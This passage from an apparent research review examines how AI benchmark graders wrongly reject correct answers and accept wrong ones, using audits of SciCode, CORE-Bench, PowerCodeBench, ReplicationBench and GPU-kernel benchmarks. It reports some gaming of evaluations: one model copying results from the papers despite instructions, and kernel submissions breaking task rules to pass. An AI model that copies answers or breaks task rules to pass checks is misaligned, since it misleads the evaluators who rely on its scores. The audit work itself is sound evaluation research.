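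Real model errors can be this concentrated. Ran and colleagues ran 16 model configurations three times each on a problem about effective gravity, and 27 of the 48 runs returned the same wrong value. On another problem, 21 runs left out the same factor. An error set without these two mistakes would be a poor test of how the grader handles the answers models give to those problems.

In another example, from GPUPhysBench, one agent's program for cloth collisions sometimes searched the same group of particles twice, so it counted a few contacts twice. This mistake doesn't fit neatly into any of the five planted classes, and its ratio of 2.2 was lower than that of every planted error except the reversed gravity. Sun and colleagues could study it because the grader rejected the program. A program with a similar bug that duplicated fewer contacts might have passed and been counted as correct.

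The small number of planted errors also limits the result. Even if the 36 errors were a random sample of the errors agents make, the true miss rate could be up to about 8%, by the rule of three. The errors come from only nine tasks, so the tolerances of the other 41 have not been tested against planted errors.

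## Expert re-examination of answers marked wrong

Planted errors show how a grader handles mistakes that a tester thought of. Experts can also check a grader by re-examining real answers that it rejected. Several such reviews in 2025 and 2026 found that many of the rejected answers were right.

### The audit of SciCode

By mid-2026, SciCode no longer separated the strongest models. On a public leaderboard, GPT-5.6 Sol and its predecessor GPT-5.5 both solved 56% of subproblems, and the highest score was 60%. To find out whether the models or the tests were limiting scores, Hu and colleagues audited each of the 65 test problems.

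Expert reviewers ran each reference solution against its own tests, rederived the expected results from the science, and looked for points where a competent reader could reach a different answer. They then corrected the prompt, the stored value or the test. A second expert tried to reproduce each defect and refute each correction, and some corrections failed this check. In an electromagnetism problem, one change to the symmetry of a field led to a second audit and new tests for six later steps.

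The audit found 263 defects. One affected an entire problem, about focusing a laser beam, whose description doesn't determine a unique answer. Hu and colleagues dropped that problem, corrected the other 262 defects, and released the remaining 64 problems as SciCode-Verified.

| Kind of defect | Rejects correct work | Too lenient | Neutral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific | 150 | 6 | 21 | 177 |
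| Surface | 42 | 2 | 41 | 85 |
| Total | 192 | 8 | 62 | 262 |

Recognizing a scientific defect requires knowledge of the physics or mathematics. Surface defects are slips in the text or code, such as a prompt that gave the reduced Planck constant as "times 10⁻³⁴" without the number in front. Neutral defects, such as spelling mistakes, should not change a grade.

The 192 defects that cause correct work to be rejected affect 155 of the 287 remaining subproblems (54%). They affect a larger share of the main problems, 58 of 64 (91%), because one faulty step can make the whole main problem fail.

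### Why correct programs failed

The 177 scientific defects fall into seven groups:

| Group | Defects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt leaves a convention open | 77 | Sign in a matrix factorization (problem 74) |
| The reference or a given formula is wrong | 33 | Rotation of a light beam (problem 22) |
| The result depends on the random-number sequence | 22 | Energy of helium (problem 68) |
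| The test input is uninformative or unsuitable | 14 | Lanczos method (problem 5) |
| The tolerance is too tight | 13 | Helium wavefunction and electron gas (problems 30 and 67) |
| The prompt contradicts the reference | 9 | Optical filter (problem 8) |
| The target is invalid or irreproducible | 9 | Laser beam through a lens (problem 28) |

Problem 74 asks for the QR factorization of a matrix A. The factorization writes A as a product QR, where Q has perpendicular columns of length one and R has only zeros below its diagonal. Householder's method uses reflections to create those zeros one column at a time. The last column of a square matrix has nothing below the diagonal, so a program can stop before it or apply one more reflection, which only changes signs. In one test, the last diagonal entry of R is +1.498 if the program stops and −1.498 if it continues.

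Both answers are valid. Let D be the identity matrix with its last diagonal entry changed to −1. Then D² = I, and

(QD)(DR) = QR = A

The stored answer had the minus sign, so a program that stopped before the extra reflection failed. Hu and colleagues added that reflection to the prompt. They could instead have changed the test to check that Q and R have the right properties and multiply to give A, which would have accepted both versions.

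In problem 22, the reference was wrong. The program must describe a light beam from a new position and angle, using a matrix of rotation coefficients. This matrix must be unitary, meaning that multiplying it by its conjugate transpose gives the identity. SciCode's formula had −2 instead of +2, and the resulting matrix deviated from unitarity by about 0.3 to 0.6. With the sign corrected, the formula reproduces the known coefficients to within 10⁻¹⁴. The wrong formula appeared in the background text and had also produced the stored values, so the tests failed programs that derived the right coefficients and could pass programs that copied the formula.

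The original test in problem 68 depended on the exact sequence of random numbers. The problem estimates the energy of a helium atom by diffusion Monte Carlo, which moves a population of random walkers and copies or removes them according to their energy. The test fixed the random seed and required every energy in the run to match a stored list. A correct program that draws random numbers in a different order produces a different list, even though its average is right. The new test accepts any average within 0.05 hartree (the atomic unit of energy) of the known value, −2.9037.

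That window may now be too wide. The simpler Hartree–Fock method, which treats each electron as moving in the average field of the other, gives about −2.862, only 0.042 from the known value. The window would therefore accept this answer even though it comes from the wrong analysis. In the checks by Hu and colleagues, correct runs stayed within about 0.022 of the known value, even with an allowance for random error. The square-root rule in the previous section gives a tolerance of √(0.022 × 0.042), or about 0.03, which would accept the correct runs and reject the Hartree–Fock result.

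A test in Problem 67, on a layered electron gas, compared a matrix calculation with an exact formula and allowed a relative difference of only 10⁻¹⁵. Neighboring double-precision numbers near 1 are about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart, so this tolerance left room for only a few rounding errors. Hu and colleagues estimated that a correct program could be off by 10⁻¹³ or more, and raised the tolerance to 10⁻⁸.

In problem 30, the stored value consisted largely of rounding error. The test estimated a second derivative numerically, dividing a small difference by the square of the step size. With a step of 10⁻⁴, for example, a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ becomes 10⁻⁸. The test then compared the error of this estimate with the reference program's error, so a program could pass only if it rounded its numbers in the same way.

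The Lanczos method in problem 5 builds a set of perpendicular vectors by repeatedly multiplying a starting vector by a matrix. In the first test, the matrix and the vector were both unchanged when the order of their entries was reversed, so every later vector had the same symmetry. Only four perpendicular vectors of this kind exist at the size used, but the test asked for six. In exact arithmetic, the method breaks down after the fourth vector, but in practice a program may continue with rounding noise. This made the stored answer ambiguous, and a flawed program could pass. Using an asymmetric starting vector fixed both issues.

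The remaining two groups are simpler. In problem 8, the instructions were to exclude frequencies at the edge of a filter, but the reference included them. A program that followed the instructions failed because its output differed from the reference in about 0.45% of pixels. In problem 28, Hu and colleagues tried four standard ways of calculating how a laser beam passes through a lens. None reproduced the stored result, which also contradicted a later step.

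### Tests that were too lenient

The eight defects classed as too lenient are all in the tests. The table shows what each test failed to check and how Hu and colleagues changed it:

| Step | What could go unnoticed | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1, Lanczos method | A flawed iteration | Use an asymmetric starting vector |
| 22.2, rotation coefficients | Wrong normalization, in two of three tests | Add four general rotations |
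| 22.3, beam from a new position | A wrong sign or complex conjugate | Add a source outside the plane z = 0 |
| 43.3, fiber laser | A wrong output power, in the last test | Require more than 50 W |
| 52.1, hydrogen equation | A missing potential | Use a nonzero wavefunction |
| 52.4, hydrogen energies | A wrong energy for the first state | Check the energy as well as the angular momentum |
| 66.6, energy between graphene layers | An energy far below the reference | Make the tolerance two-sided |
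| 79.1, particle motion | Wrong handling of the starting position | Add a test that starts at x = 1 |

Zeros in the inputs caused several of these gaps. Step 52.1 asks for the derivatives in the equation for a hydrogen-like atom:

u″ = [l(l + 1)/r² − 2Z/r − E]·u

Here u is the wavefunction, r the distance from the nucleus, l the angular momentum, Z the nuclear charge and E the energy. All three tests set u to zero, so u″ was zero whatever the value of the expression in brackets. A function that always returned zero for u″ passed every test. In step 79.1, the particle always started at x = 0, so a program could mishandle the starting position without changing the result.

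Two of the others were coding slips. The test in step 52.4 compared a pair of numbers, the angular momentum and the energy, but passed if either matched. An atom with the right angular momentum and an energy of 42 would have passed, although the energy of a bound state must be negative. Step 66.6 contained the misplaced parenthesis mentioned earlier:

`np.abs(energy - energy_ref < 2)`

As written, the test accepts any energy below the reference plus 2. Closing the parenthesis before `< 2` makes the test two-sided.

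Not every entry in the table let a wrong answer through. The wrong normalizations in step 22.2 passed two of the three tests but failed the third, which was enough to fail the step. The correction to the laser test is incomplete because it sets a minimum output power but no maximum. Answers of 60 W and 5,000 W would both pass the corrected test.

Eight is probably an undercount, because each defect has only one label, even if it both rejects correct work and accepts incorrect work. Step 21.2 asks how strongly a semiconductor alloy absorbs light. Two of its three reference values were zero and the third was around 10⁻²⁷, far below `allclose`'s default absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁸. A function that always returned zero therefore passed the whole step, but the audit labels this defect as one that rejects correct work. A defect in step 16.2 has the same label, although the test matrix was so nearly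 diagonal that a program could pass by sorting the diagonal entries instead of computing eigenvalues.

The audit also missed at least one gap. Hu and colleagues list four defects in the Haldane problem but don't mention that the tests of its energy matrix can't detect a missing t₁. They note that the test for the next step compared unrounded Chern numbers too strictly. The corrected test probably rounds them to whole numbers, which would be fairer to correct programs, but then a missing t₁ could no longer show up in the decimals.

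Some outside evidence also suggests that benchmark defects may cause correct answers to be rejected and wrong ones to be accepted. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) tested an AI code auditor on SciCode solutions and examined 20 of the problems it flagged in cases where the code had passed. Some concerned contradictory instructions, and others concerned tests too weak to tell different outputs apart. The study did not establish which of the flagged problems were real, so it gives no error rate.

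### Twelve models on the corrected tests

Hu and colleagues ran twelve models on the original and corrected versions of the same 64 problems. Every run included background text, and a solution passed if it worked in either an older or a newer software environment.

| Model | Subproblems, original | Subproblems, corrected | Main problems, original | Main problems, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
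| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.2% | 98.3% | 23.4% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.7% | 95.1% | 20.3% | 90.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.5% | 97.2% | 17.2% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 51.6% | 92.0% | 18.8% | 84.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.2% | 89.5% | 23.4% | 81.2% |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 51.9% | 89.9% | 26.6% | 79.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.0% | 92.3% | 25.0% | 78.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 50.2% | 90.2% | 17.2% | 78.1% |
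| Muse Spark 1.1 | 59.9% | 91.3% | 23.4% | 76.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 60.3% | 89.2% | 21.9% | 76.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 50.2% | 84.3% | 15.6% | 70.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 45.3% | 83.7% | 9.4% | 68.8% |

On the corrected version, every model gained at least 29 percentage points on subproblems and 53 on main problems. In the main-problem ranking, Seed 2.1 Pro fell from first to sixth, and Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from joint ninth to third. GPT-5.5 solved two more main problems than DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview on the original version and eight more on the corrected one.

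The exact ranks mean little, however. On the corrected version, six models solved between 49 and 52 main problems, and another run could easily reorder them. All the results come from single runs, except the corrected scores of the two DeepSeek Preview models, which are averages of three runs with an earlier version of the evaluation software.

The corrected prompts also contain more information than the originals, so the gains don't directly measure how many correct answers the old tests rejected. To separate the two effects, Hu and colleagues graded the models' original answers again with the corrected tests. These are the numbers of subproblems solved, out of 287:

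| Model | Original answers, original tests | Original answers, corrected tests | New answers to corrected prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 160 | 200 | 273 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 165 | 196 | 279 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 152 | 175 | 265 |
| GLM-5.2 | 144 | 168 | 242 |

Correcting the tests alone accounts for 20% to 35% of each model's gain. For GPT-5.5, the net increase of 40 is 31% of the 127 answers the original tests had rejected. For the other three models, the share is between 17% and 25%. The effect on main problems was larger in relative terms. GPT-5.5 went from 13 solved to 25 with the same code.

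These percentages probably understate the rate of false rejection. A valid answer to the original Householder question still fails if it uses the other sign, because the correction is to the prompt. Some corrections also changed a function's inputs or outputs, so old code could fail for that reason.

The rest of the gain is harder to interpret because it reflects both clearer prompts and a new set of answers. Some prompts may also have become easier. Hu and colleagues say they preserved the scientific difficulty, but their corrections sometimes add formulas. For a problem about particles held by lasers, they list the missing trap-stiffness formula as a defect in the prompt. Yet they treated it as a limit of the model when Claude Opus 4.8, working without the background text, left out the trap stiffness. Deciding whether a formula is a necessary specification or something a competent solver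 should know is partly a matter of judgment.

The corrected tests still reject real mistakes. They rejected an answer to that same problem in which Gemini 3.5 Flash, working without the background text, doubled the trap stiffness. They also rejected answers to a problem about light scattered from a layered material, in which the models used k instead of the correct 2k for the momentum transferred to the material.

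The audit's main limit is that Hu and colleagues did all the reviewing themselves. The second expert checked the first one's findings instead of searching independently, so the study doesn't measure how often two experts would find the same defects. They identified 109 of the 262 defects during the review. They found the other 153 by comparing the original files with the corrected ones, then confirmed them. Grouping the edits differently would change the total, but not the results of regrading unchanged answers.

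### Regrading CORE-Bench by hand

The CORE-Bench review began with an unusually strong result from Claude Opus 4.5. The model had scored 42% with the benchmark team's own agent software, but when the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran it with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it scored 78% under the same automatic grader. Carlini also reported several apparent grading errors, and the score rose to 95% after the team checked them by hand.

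*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* attributes the wrongly rejected answers mainly to the zero-width prediction intervals described earlier, which rejected tiny floating-point differences, and to some questions having more than one reasonable interpretation. The agent also often used a valid method that the developers had not anticipated. The team accepted its answers on eight tasks and removed a ninth because the required dataset was no longer online. Two failures remained, one caused by incompatible software packages and the other by picking the wrong results.

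The stated counts are slightly inconsistent if all nine tasks were originally failures. The automatic score on the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard is 77.78%, or 35 of 45 tasks. Changing eight failures to passes and removing another would give 43 of 44, or 97.7%, with one failure left. The leaderboard's regraded score is 95.5%, or 42 of 44, which matches the two remaining failures.

The total of 42 has two simple explanations. One of the eight regraded tasks may already have counted as a pass, so the regrading added only seven. Or the agent may originally have passed the task that the team removed, leaving 34 passes, and all eight regraded tasks added new ones. The grader would then have passed an answer to a task that the team considered impossible to reproduce, which may have been a false acceptance. The announcement doesn't say which explanation is right.

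The grader rejected seven or eight correct answers. If every answer it passed was correct, that is 17% to 19% of the agent's 42 correct answers.

Such errors were harder to notice when the benchmark was new, because the best agents solved only about 20% of tasks and a few false rejections were mixed in with 36 failures out of 45, most of them genuine. When only ten failures remained, most were false rejections. Anthropic makes the related point that, in agent evaluations generally, frontier models can find creative solutions that a fixed test doesn't allow for.

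The regrading covered only this run. The second entry on the leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Code, still has its automatic score of 62%. A manual review might have raised that score too, so the fair comparison is between the two automatic scores, 78% and 62%.

### Physics solutions that the experts had to correct

A strong model can also expose mistakes in the reference answers. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, each with an expert's solution. They turned symbolic answers into numerical ones by assigning values to the variables, which avoids having to judge whether two differently written formulas are equivalent. For example, they asked for the rate at which hypothetical particles called axions turn into light, calculated for two particular masses, instead of only a formula for the rate.

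GPT-6-Astra, with web access, at first appeared to get several problems wrong. Chandra and colleagues consulted the experts who had supplied those problems and found subtle mistakes in the original solutions. The corrected solutions all agreed with the agent's answers, and its final score was 49 out of 50. Chandra and colleagues don't say how many solutions were corrected, but each one changes the score by two percentage points.

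Agreement between the experts and the agent on a number that is hard to guess is good evidence that the agent was right. But the experts knew the agent's answer, which may have influenced them, so an independent derivation by someone who had not seen it would be stronger evidence. The experts did not excuse every failure. Claude Opus 5.5 failed four problems, one because it took the starting data from a related paper instead of the prompt.

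Chandra and colleagues also found two problems whose prompts did not specify a convention. They changed the answer key to accept all the conventions that appeared in their runs. This is fair to those agents, but a future agent could still be marked wrong for using another valid convention. As with most of the SciCode results, each agent's score comes from a single run.

### The selection effect

When experts review only the answers marked wrong, they can correct mistaken fails but will miss any wrong answers that were marked correct. If the set of questions stays the same, the score cannot fall, and the review may move it further from the true score.

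In the invented example from the first section, the grader scored the agent at 84% when its true score was 80%. Experts who check only the 160 rejected answers find the 40 that are correct and raise the score to 88%. Each of their decisions is right, but the error in the score has doubled from four points to eight. To reach 80%, they would also have to find the 80 wrong answers that the grader accepted.

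The team that regraded CORE-Bench rechecked answers that Claude Opus 4.5 had apparently got wrong, but did not report a similar check of its passes. The result is good evidence of false rejections, but it doesn't establish that all 42 passes were deserved. The corrections to the experts' solutions in TheoPhysEval also started from the agent's apparent errors. An agent that made the same mistake as the expert would have passed without prompting a review. Such shared mistakes may be rare on unpublished problems, but nobody measured how often they occurred.

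In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit six benchmarks of physics questions with definite final answers. For four of the benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. They attributed 12 of these 250 failures to the model, 143 to a flawed question or reference answer, and 95 to the grader rejecting a correct answer.

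One of the four was the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test written by experts. The physicists found flaws in 86 of the 98 questions they reviewed and dropped them, which left 116 of the original 202. GPT-5.6-Sol's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. But if the model had also failed those 86 questions in the runs used for the original score, dropping them would alone have raised its average to 82.3%, so the rise doesn't show that the old grading had marked correct answers wrong. Any flawed questions that the model passed stayed in the benchmark.

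Reviews that don't start from failures can reach very different results on the same benchmark. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), which selected questions by format, reports wrong or unphysical reference answers for 16 of the 99 physics questions it reviewed closely. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 86 flawed questions also include ambiguous ones.

Ansari and colleagues reviewed all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and other condensed matter, and found flaws in 30. GPT-5.6-Sol had passed 36 of the 50 at least once in four attempts, so a review limited to the 14 it never passed would have missed at least 16 of the flawed questions. A flaw doesn't necessarily make an accepted answer wrong, since a model may happen to choose the convention the question's writer intended, but checking this requires examining the question.

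The selection effect applies only partly to SciCode-Verified. Hu and colleagues examined every problem, whether or not models had passed it, and made some tests stricter, so their corrections could lower a score. When they regraded the original answers, the stricter tests changed up to six per model from pass to fail. Step 8.1, the optical filter, was one of the steps where this happened. Its original reference kept frequencies that the prompt said to exclude, so only programs that ignored the instruction had passed.

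But the audit was better suited to finding strict tests than lenient ones. Running a reference solution against its own tests can reveal a wrong stored value, but a correct reference also passes a test that is far too lenient. To find lenient tests, the reviewers had to think of a wrong program that would pass, and they don't report doing this systematically for every step. So although they found 192 defects that could cause false rejections and eight that could cause false acceptances, false rejections aren't necessarily 24 times as common.

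## Audits of answers marked right

To count the wrong answers a benchmark has marked right, reviewers have to sample the passing answers and check how each program arrived at its number, because reviews of rejected answers cannot reveal these errors. Wu, Wang and Fan (2026) did this for programs that simulate electricity grids in *Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation*. They estimate that 18.5% of the answers accepted in their main set-up came from programs that had not done the requested analysis.

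PowerCodeBench contains 2,000 tasks for pandapower, a Python library for grid simulation. In a typical task, the agent writes a program that loads a named grid, makes a change such as disconnecting a line, runs a simulation and returns one number from the result. The grader runs the program and compares its number with the output of a reference program. Whole numbers and yes-or-no answers must match exactly, while decimals may differ by up to 1%, with an absolute tolerance of 0.001 for small values. The grader doesn't check which grid the program loaded, what it changed or which simulation it ran.

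### A wrong analysis with a matching number

Wu and colleagues describe a program that was supposed to run a DC power flow. A power-flow calculation works out the voltages and flows in a grid from the supply and demand at each point. The AC version solves the full nonlinear equations, and the DC version is a linear approximation. The program called pandapower's AC function with the setting `method='dc'`, which the library ignores without warning, so the program ran the AC calculation instead. A reviewer who only read the code could easily miss this, but rerunning the program showed that its result was identical to that of an ordinary AC calculation and different from that of pandapower's DC function.

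Whether the grader catches this mistake depends on the grid. Take an invented grid with two points, both at normal voltage, joined by a line that loses no power and has a reactance of 0.1. In the relative units that engineers use, the power P on the line and the angle θ between the two voltages, in radians, satisfy

- AC: P = sin θ / 0.1
- DC: P = θ / 0.1

Suppose the task asks for the DC angle in degrees and the program reports the AC angle:

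| Power on the line | DC angle (reference) | AC angle (submitted) | Difference | Verdict at 1% | Verdict at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.865° | 2.866° | 0.04% | Pass | Pass |
| 1 | 5.730° | 5.739° | 0.17% | Pass | Fail |
| 3 | 17.189° | 17.458° | 1.6% | Fail | Fail |

The program makes the same mistake in every row, but it passes when the line is lightly loaded because sin θ is then almost equal to θ. If the task had asked for the power arriving at the far end of the line, the two methods would have given exactly the same number, so the program would have passed at any tolerance.

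A wrong analysis matters even when its number is acceptable, because an engineer who reused this program on a heavily loaded line would get the wrong angle and have no reference value to check it against. A grader that ran it at all three loads, as SciCode does with its test inputs, would have rejected the program.

### How the engineers checked the passes

The audit covered 610 accepted outputs from two set-ups. In the baseline, the model received only the task and then had up to three attempts to repair its program using error messages. In the full method, it also received relevant parts of the pandapower documentation and was told when its program ran but gave the wrong number, though not what the right number was. Some of the full method's passes therefore came from retries after the grader had rejected an earlier answer, which gives a wrong analysis more chances to match the right number.

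Wu and colleagues reran each program and recorded five things:

- the grid it used and the changes it made
- the type of simulation it ran, and whether that simulation reached a solution
- whether the power balanced and the voltages were plausible
- which entry of the results table it printed
- whether the printed number really came from the simulation

For the last check, they searched the code for a copied answer and altered the grid to see whether the output changed.

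These checks flagged 332 outputs. Two practising power engineers then judged each one independently and agreed on 313. A further round challenged every ruling that a flagged output was a false acceptance. It overturned seven and attributed two more to a defective task. Since this round could only lower the number of false acceptances, the final count is more likely to be too low than too high. The review also covered the 278 outputs that the checks had not flagged and found another 14 false acceptances.

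The rules allowed any mathematically equivalent method and any choice of method that the task left open. They counted a missing change to the grid as a false acceptance even if it did not affect the requested number. This is stricter than checking whether the number is right, but it fits the aim of testing whether the program did what the task asked.

After excluding 38 outputs whose tasks were ambiguous or defective, the audit found 143 false acceptances among 572 outputs. The errors included the wrong grid or type of simulation, forgotten changes, sign and index mistakes, and numbers from the wrong table or column.

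### How many passes were wrong

The raw share, 25%, is a poor estimate for either set-up because the sample mixes the two and includes too many outputs from the smallest model. Wu and colleagues therefore weighted the sample to match all the accepted answers. For the ten open-weight models with the full method, the false acceptance share, meaning the share of matching outputs that did not do the requested analysis, is 18.5% (95% interval 15.1% to 22.0%).

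More capable models had lower shares:

| Models | Full method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 45.0% | no accepted answers |
| Open-weight, 7 to 32 billion parameters | 21.3% | 56.1% |
| Open-weight, 70 to 120 billion parameters | 18.5% | 35.3% |
| Llama 405B, Qwen3-Coder 480B and Qwen3-Coder-Next | 14.7% | 26.5% |
| Four mid-tier commercial models | 12.7% | not audited |

The two columns come from different sets of tasks, because the baseline solved far fewer. For a fairer comparison, Wu and colleagues drew 170 cases in which the same model had passed the same task with both methods:

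| | Full method did the requested analysis | Full method did another analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline did the requested analysis | 108 | 4 |
| Baseline did another analysis | 41 | 17 |

The false acceptance share was 34.1% for the baseline (58 of 170) and 12.4% for the full method (21 of 170). An ordinary score would count all 340 outputs as correct. The documentation probably explains much of the difference, because many of the errors came from misunderstanding what a pandapower function does or where it stores its results.

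The audit doesn't report a miss rate, but its figures allow a rough estimate. With the full method, the ten open-weight models passed 49.2% of tasks on average. Of 1,000 outputs, the grader would accept 492, about 91 of them wrongly, and reject 508. If all the rejected outputs were wrong, the grader would miss 91 of 599 wrong outputs, or about 15%. With the baseline, the models passed 11.7% of tasks. The grader would accept 117 outputs, about 39 of them wrongly, and reject 883, for a miss rate of about 4% under the same assumption.

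The baseline has the higher false acceptance share but the lower miss rate. Many of its wrong programs crash, and any grader can reject a program that crashes, so a low miss rate may mean only that most of the mistakes were obvious.

Wu and colleagues also examined 100 rejected outputs from programs that ran but whose numbers didn't match. Of these, 89 contained real errors, eight came from the right analysis but presented the result in a form the grader couldn't match, and three involved ambiguous tasks. The sample doesn't represent all rejected outputs, but if 8% of them were correct, the estimated miss rate for the full method would rise only to about 16%. In contrast, the physics audit by Ansari and colleagues attributed only 12 of 250 failures to the model. That audit studied one of the strongest models, which makes few real mistakes, whereas most of the models on PowerCodeBench still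 failed many tasks.

### What a tighter tolerance would catch

A tolerance of 1% is loose for some of these quantities. One PowerCodeBench task asks for the lowest voltage in a 200-point grid after two changes, and the reference value is 0.9861 of the normal voltage. The grader accepts anything from about 0.976 to 0.996. Since voltages in a working grid usually stay within a few percent of normal, a program could omit one of the changes and still return a value in that range.

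Wu and colleagues regraded the audited outputs with both tolerances cut to a tenth of their original values. For the open-weight models with the full method, the stricter tolerances rejected 34 of the 84 false acceptances and only 5 of the 291 legitimate answers, and the weighted false acceptance share fell from 18.5% to 12.0%. For the commercial models, they rejected only one of the seven false acceptances and one of the 46 legitimate answers.

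The tighter tolerance is clearly better for this benchmark, but most false acceptances remain. The 50 that remain in the open-weight sample either agree with the reference to about one part in a thousand or are whole numbers or yes-or-no answers. If the question is which line carries the heaviest load, for instance, the answer may be the same whether or not the program made the requested change. As with such overlaps in planted-error tests, the remedy is to change the inputs or the question.

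### Numbers that the agent didn't compute

An agent can also pass without doing any analysis, by guessing or copying the answer. Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2025) looked for this in *ReplicationBench*, a benchmark of 111 astrophysics tasks from 20 published papers. The agent receives the data and a copy of the paper with the relevant results removed, writes its own code, and reports numbers such as how many stars in a catalogue meet four criteria. In most cases an author of the source paper wrote the tasks.

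The authors also submitted the tolerances, which allow equally correct programs to give different values because of sampling or numerical effects. Every value in a task must fall within its tolerance.

Ten authors then read the records of what agents had done on their papers. Each reviewed the paper on which agents had scored highest, for three models. They rated how well the agent understood the task and how well it carried out the work, both from 1 to 5, and whether it had cheated, from 1 (blatant) to 4 (no evidence):

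| Average rating | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding (of 5) | 4.26 | 3.08 | 3.25 |
| Execution (of 5) | 3.39 | 2.81 | 3.03 |
| Absence of cheating (of 4) | 3.58 | 3.51 | 3.85 |

The last row means the authors had doubts about some of the work. If they gave only whole-number ratings, between 16% and 49% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings were below 4. But a rating of 3 could reflect a single unexplained step, and the reviewed work included failed tasks, so these averages can't be converted into a share of false acceptances.

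The reviews were still useful because they found errors that were not visible in the submitted numbers. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to split the light from galaxies into a narrow and a broad component. It did this in the first task, but in a later one it fitted a single component and recorded the broad one as absent. It then combined properties of the two kinds of gas in one calculation. A reader who saw only the output might conclude that the galaxies had no broad component.

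Ye and colleagues also measured how many answers models could guess. They removed the tools for running code and required a best guess for every task. Models scored between 1.8% and 8.3%, depending on the model and its settings. o3 scored about 8%, half of the 16% it scored when it could run code. This shows that the tolerances and the choice of questions don't rule out guesses. It doesn't mean that half of o3's normal passes were guesses, since the normal instructions forbid guessing.

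Copying had a larger effect. When Ye and colleagues left the results in the papers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 19% to 46%, although the instructions prohibited using them. If copying explains the whole increase, 59% of the higher score consists of false acceptances. The figure comes from a single run, and the scores of GPT-5 and two newer Claude models did not rise. After removing the results and improving the instructions, Ye and colleagues saw no evidence of guessing or cheating in their final runs.

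### A comparison from GPU programming

Outside science, *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) found much higher false acceptance shares for kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. The main reason was a different kind of violation. The tasks usually require the model to write the main computation itself, but many submissions called an existing library routine instead, which gives correct output but breaks the rules.

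In the two main collections, their audit reached a verdict on 364 programs and judged that 268 of them broke the rules. Six existing graders had accepted many of these. For the graders with the lowest and highest figures, the counts were:

| Grader | Programs accepted | Rule-breaking programs accepted | False acceptance share | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA-Agent | 214 | 120 | 56% | 45% |
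| KernelGYM | 329 | 233 | 71% | 87% |

The graders differ much more in their miss rates, which are out of the 268 rule-breaking programs, than in their false acceptance shares.

Wrong outputs were far less common, with the audit finding evidence of them in 4% to 10% of accepted programs, depending on the grader. The total also depends on how strictly one reads the rules. Human reviewers allowed library calls that the program had openly declared, and the estimates based on their judgments are lower, at 44% to 52%. In a wider sample, the audit passed only about 63% of the programs that the reviewers considered clean, excluding those on which it reached no verdict.

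### Automatic second checks

Inspecting passes by hand is slow, so it would help if software could pick out the suspicious ones. The five checks that Wu and colleagues ran can be tested against the engineers' rulings:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptances | 129 | 14 | 143 |
| Legitimate answers | 170 | 259 | 429 |

The checks caught 90% of the false acceptances, but they also flagged 40% of the legitimate answers, so only 43% of the flags were right. An automatic filter based on them would discard more good answers than bad ones. Wu and colleagues instead recommend using the checks to choose which outputs an expert should read, which would reduce the number from 572 to 299 and miss 14 errors. The checks also need the benchmark's reference program for comparison, and an engineer with a new problem would not have one.

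A language model can review code without a reference program. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, GPT-5.6 Terra reviewed SciCode solutions written by Claude Haiku 4.5, of which 81 had failed SciCode's tests and 150 had passed. Terra saw the scientific description and the code but no tests. The study counted a solution as flagged if, in any reading, Terra found a problem serious enough to block it.

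| Task given to the reviewer | Readings | Failing solutions flagged | Passing solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole problem | 8 | 87.7% | 68.7% |
| The single step | 8 | 72.8% | 36.0% |
| The single step | 1 | 61.7% | 19.8% |

When the reviewer was given the whole problem as its task, it sometimes objected that the code for one step did not solve the whole problem. Naming the single step as the task removed many of these objections but also lowered recall, the share of failing solutions that the reviewer flagged. With the single step as the task, Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed its own solutions in eight readings and flagged about 26% of the failing ones and 18% of the passing ones, which is only slightly better than flagging at random.

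Even the best of these results would leave an expert with many false alarms. If 10% of passing answers were wrong and the single-reading rates applied, the reviewer would flag about 62 of the 100 wrong answers and 178 of the 900 right ones among 1,000 passes. Roughly one flag in four would be correct. With eight readings, fewer than one flag in five would be correct.

The recall figures may also overstate how well a second check would catch errors. They come from solutions that SciCode's tests had already rejected, but a second check has to find errors that the tests missed, which are probably subtler. Some of the flagged solutions that passed may really be wrong, because a few SciCode tests are too lenient.

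A further experiment in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* compared several checks on reported results. It used copies of 74 correct SciCode results, each with one planted fault. In 49 copies, the report, results file and run log were inconsistent, and a simple program that traced each number to its source caught them all. In the other 25, the same wrong value appeared in all three places. The program caught none of these, while a language model caught 23, usually by working out the result from the code, though two of those 23 findings rested on wrong calculations.

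The model also flagged 12 of the 74 unaltered items. Eight flags identified real mistakes in the study's preparation of the items, and the other four were errors by the model. Rerunning the code and comparing the output with the report missed four faults, all in results so close to zero that `allclose` accepted the wrong values at its default settings.

Tracing a number to a log shows where it came from but not whether the program did the right calculation. A language model can sometimes judge the calculation, but this experiment tested that only on programs and results small enough to check by hand.

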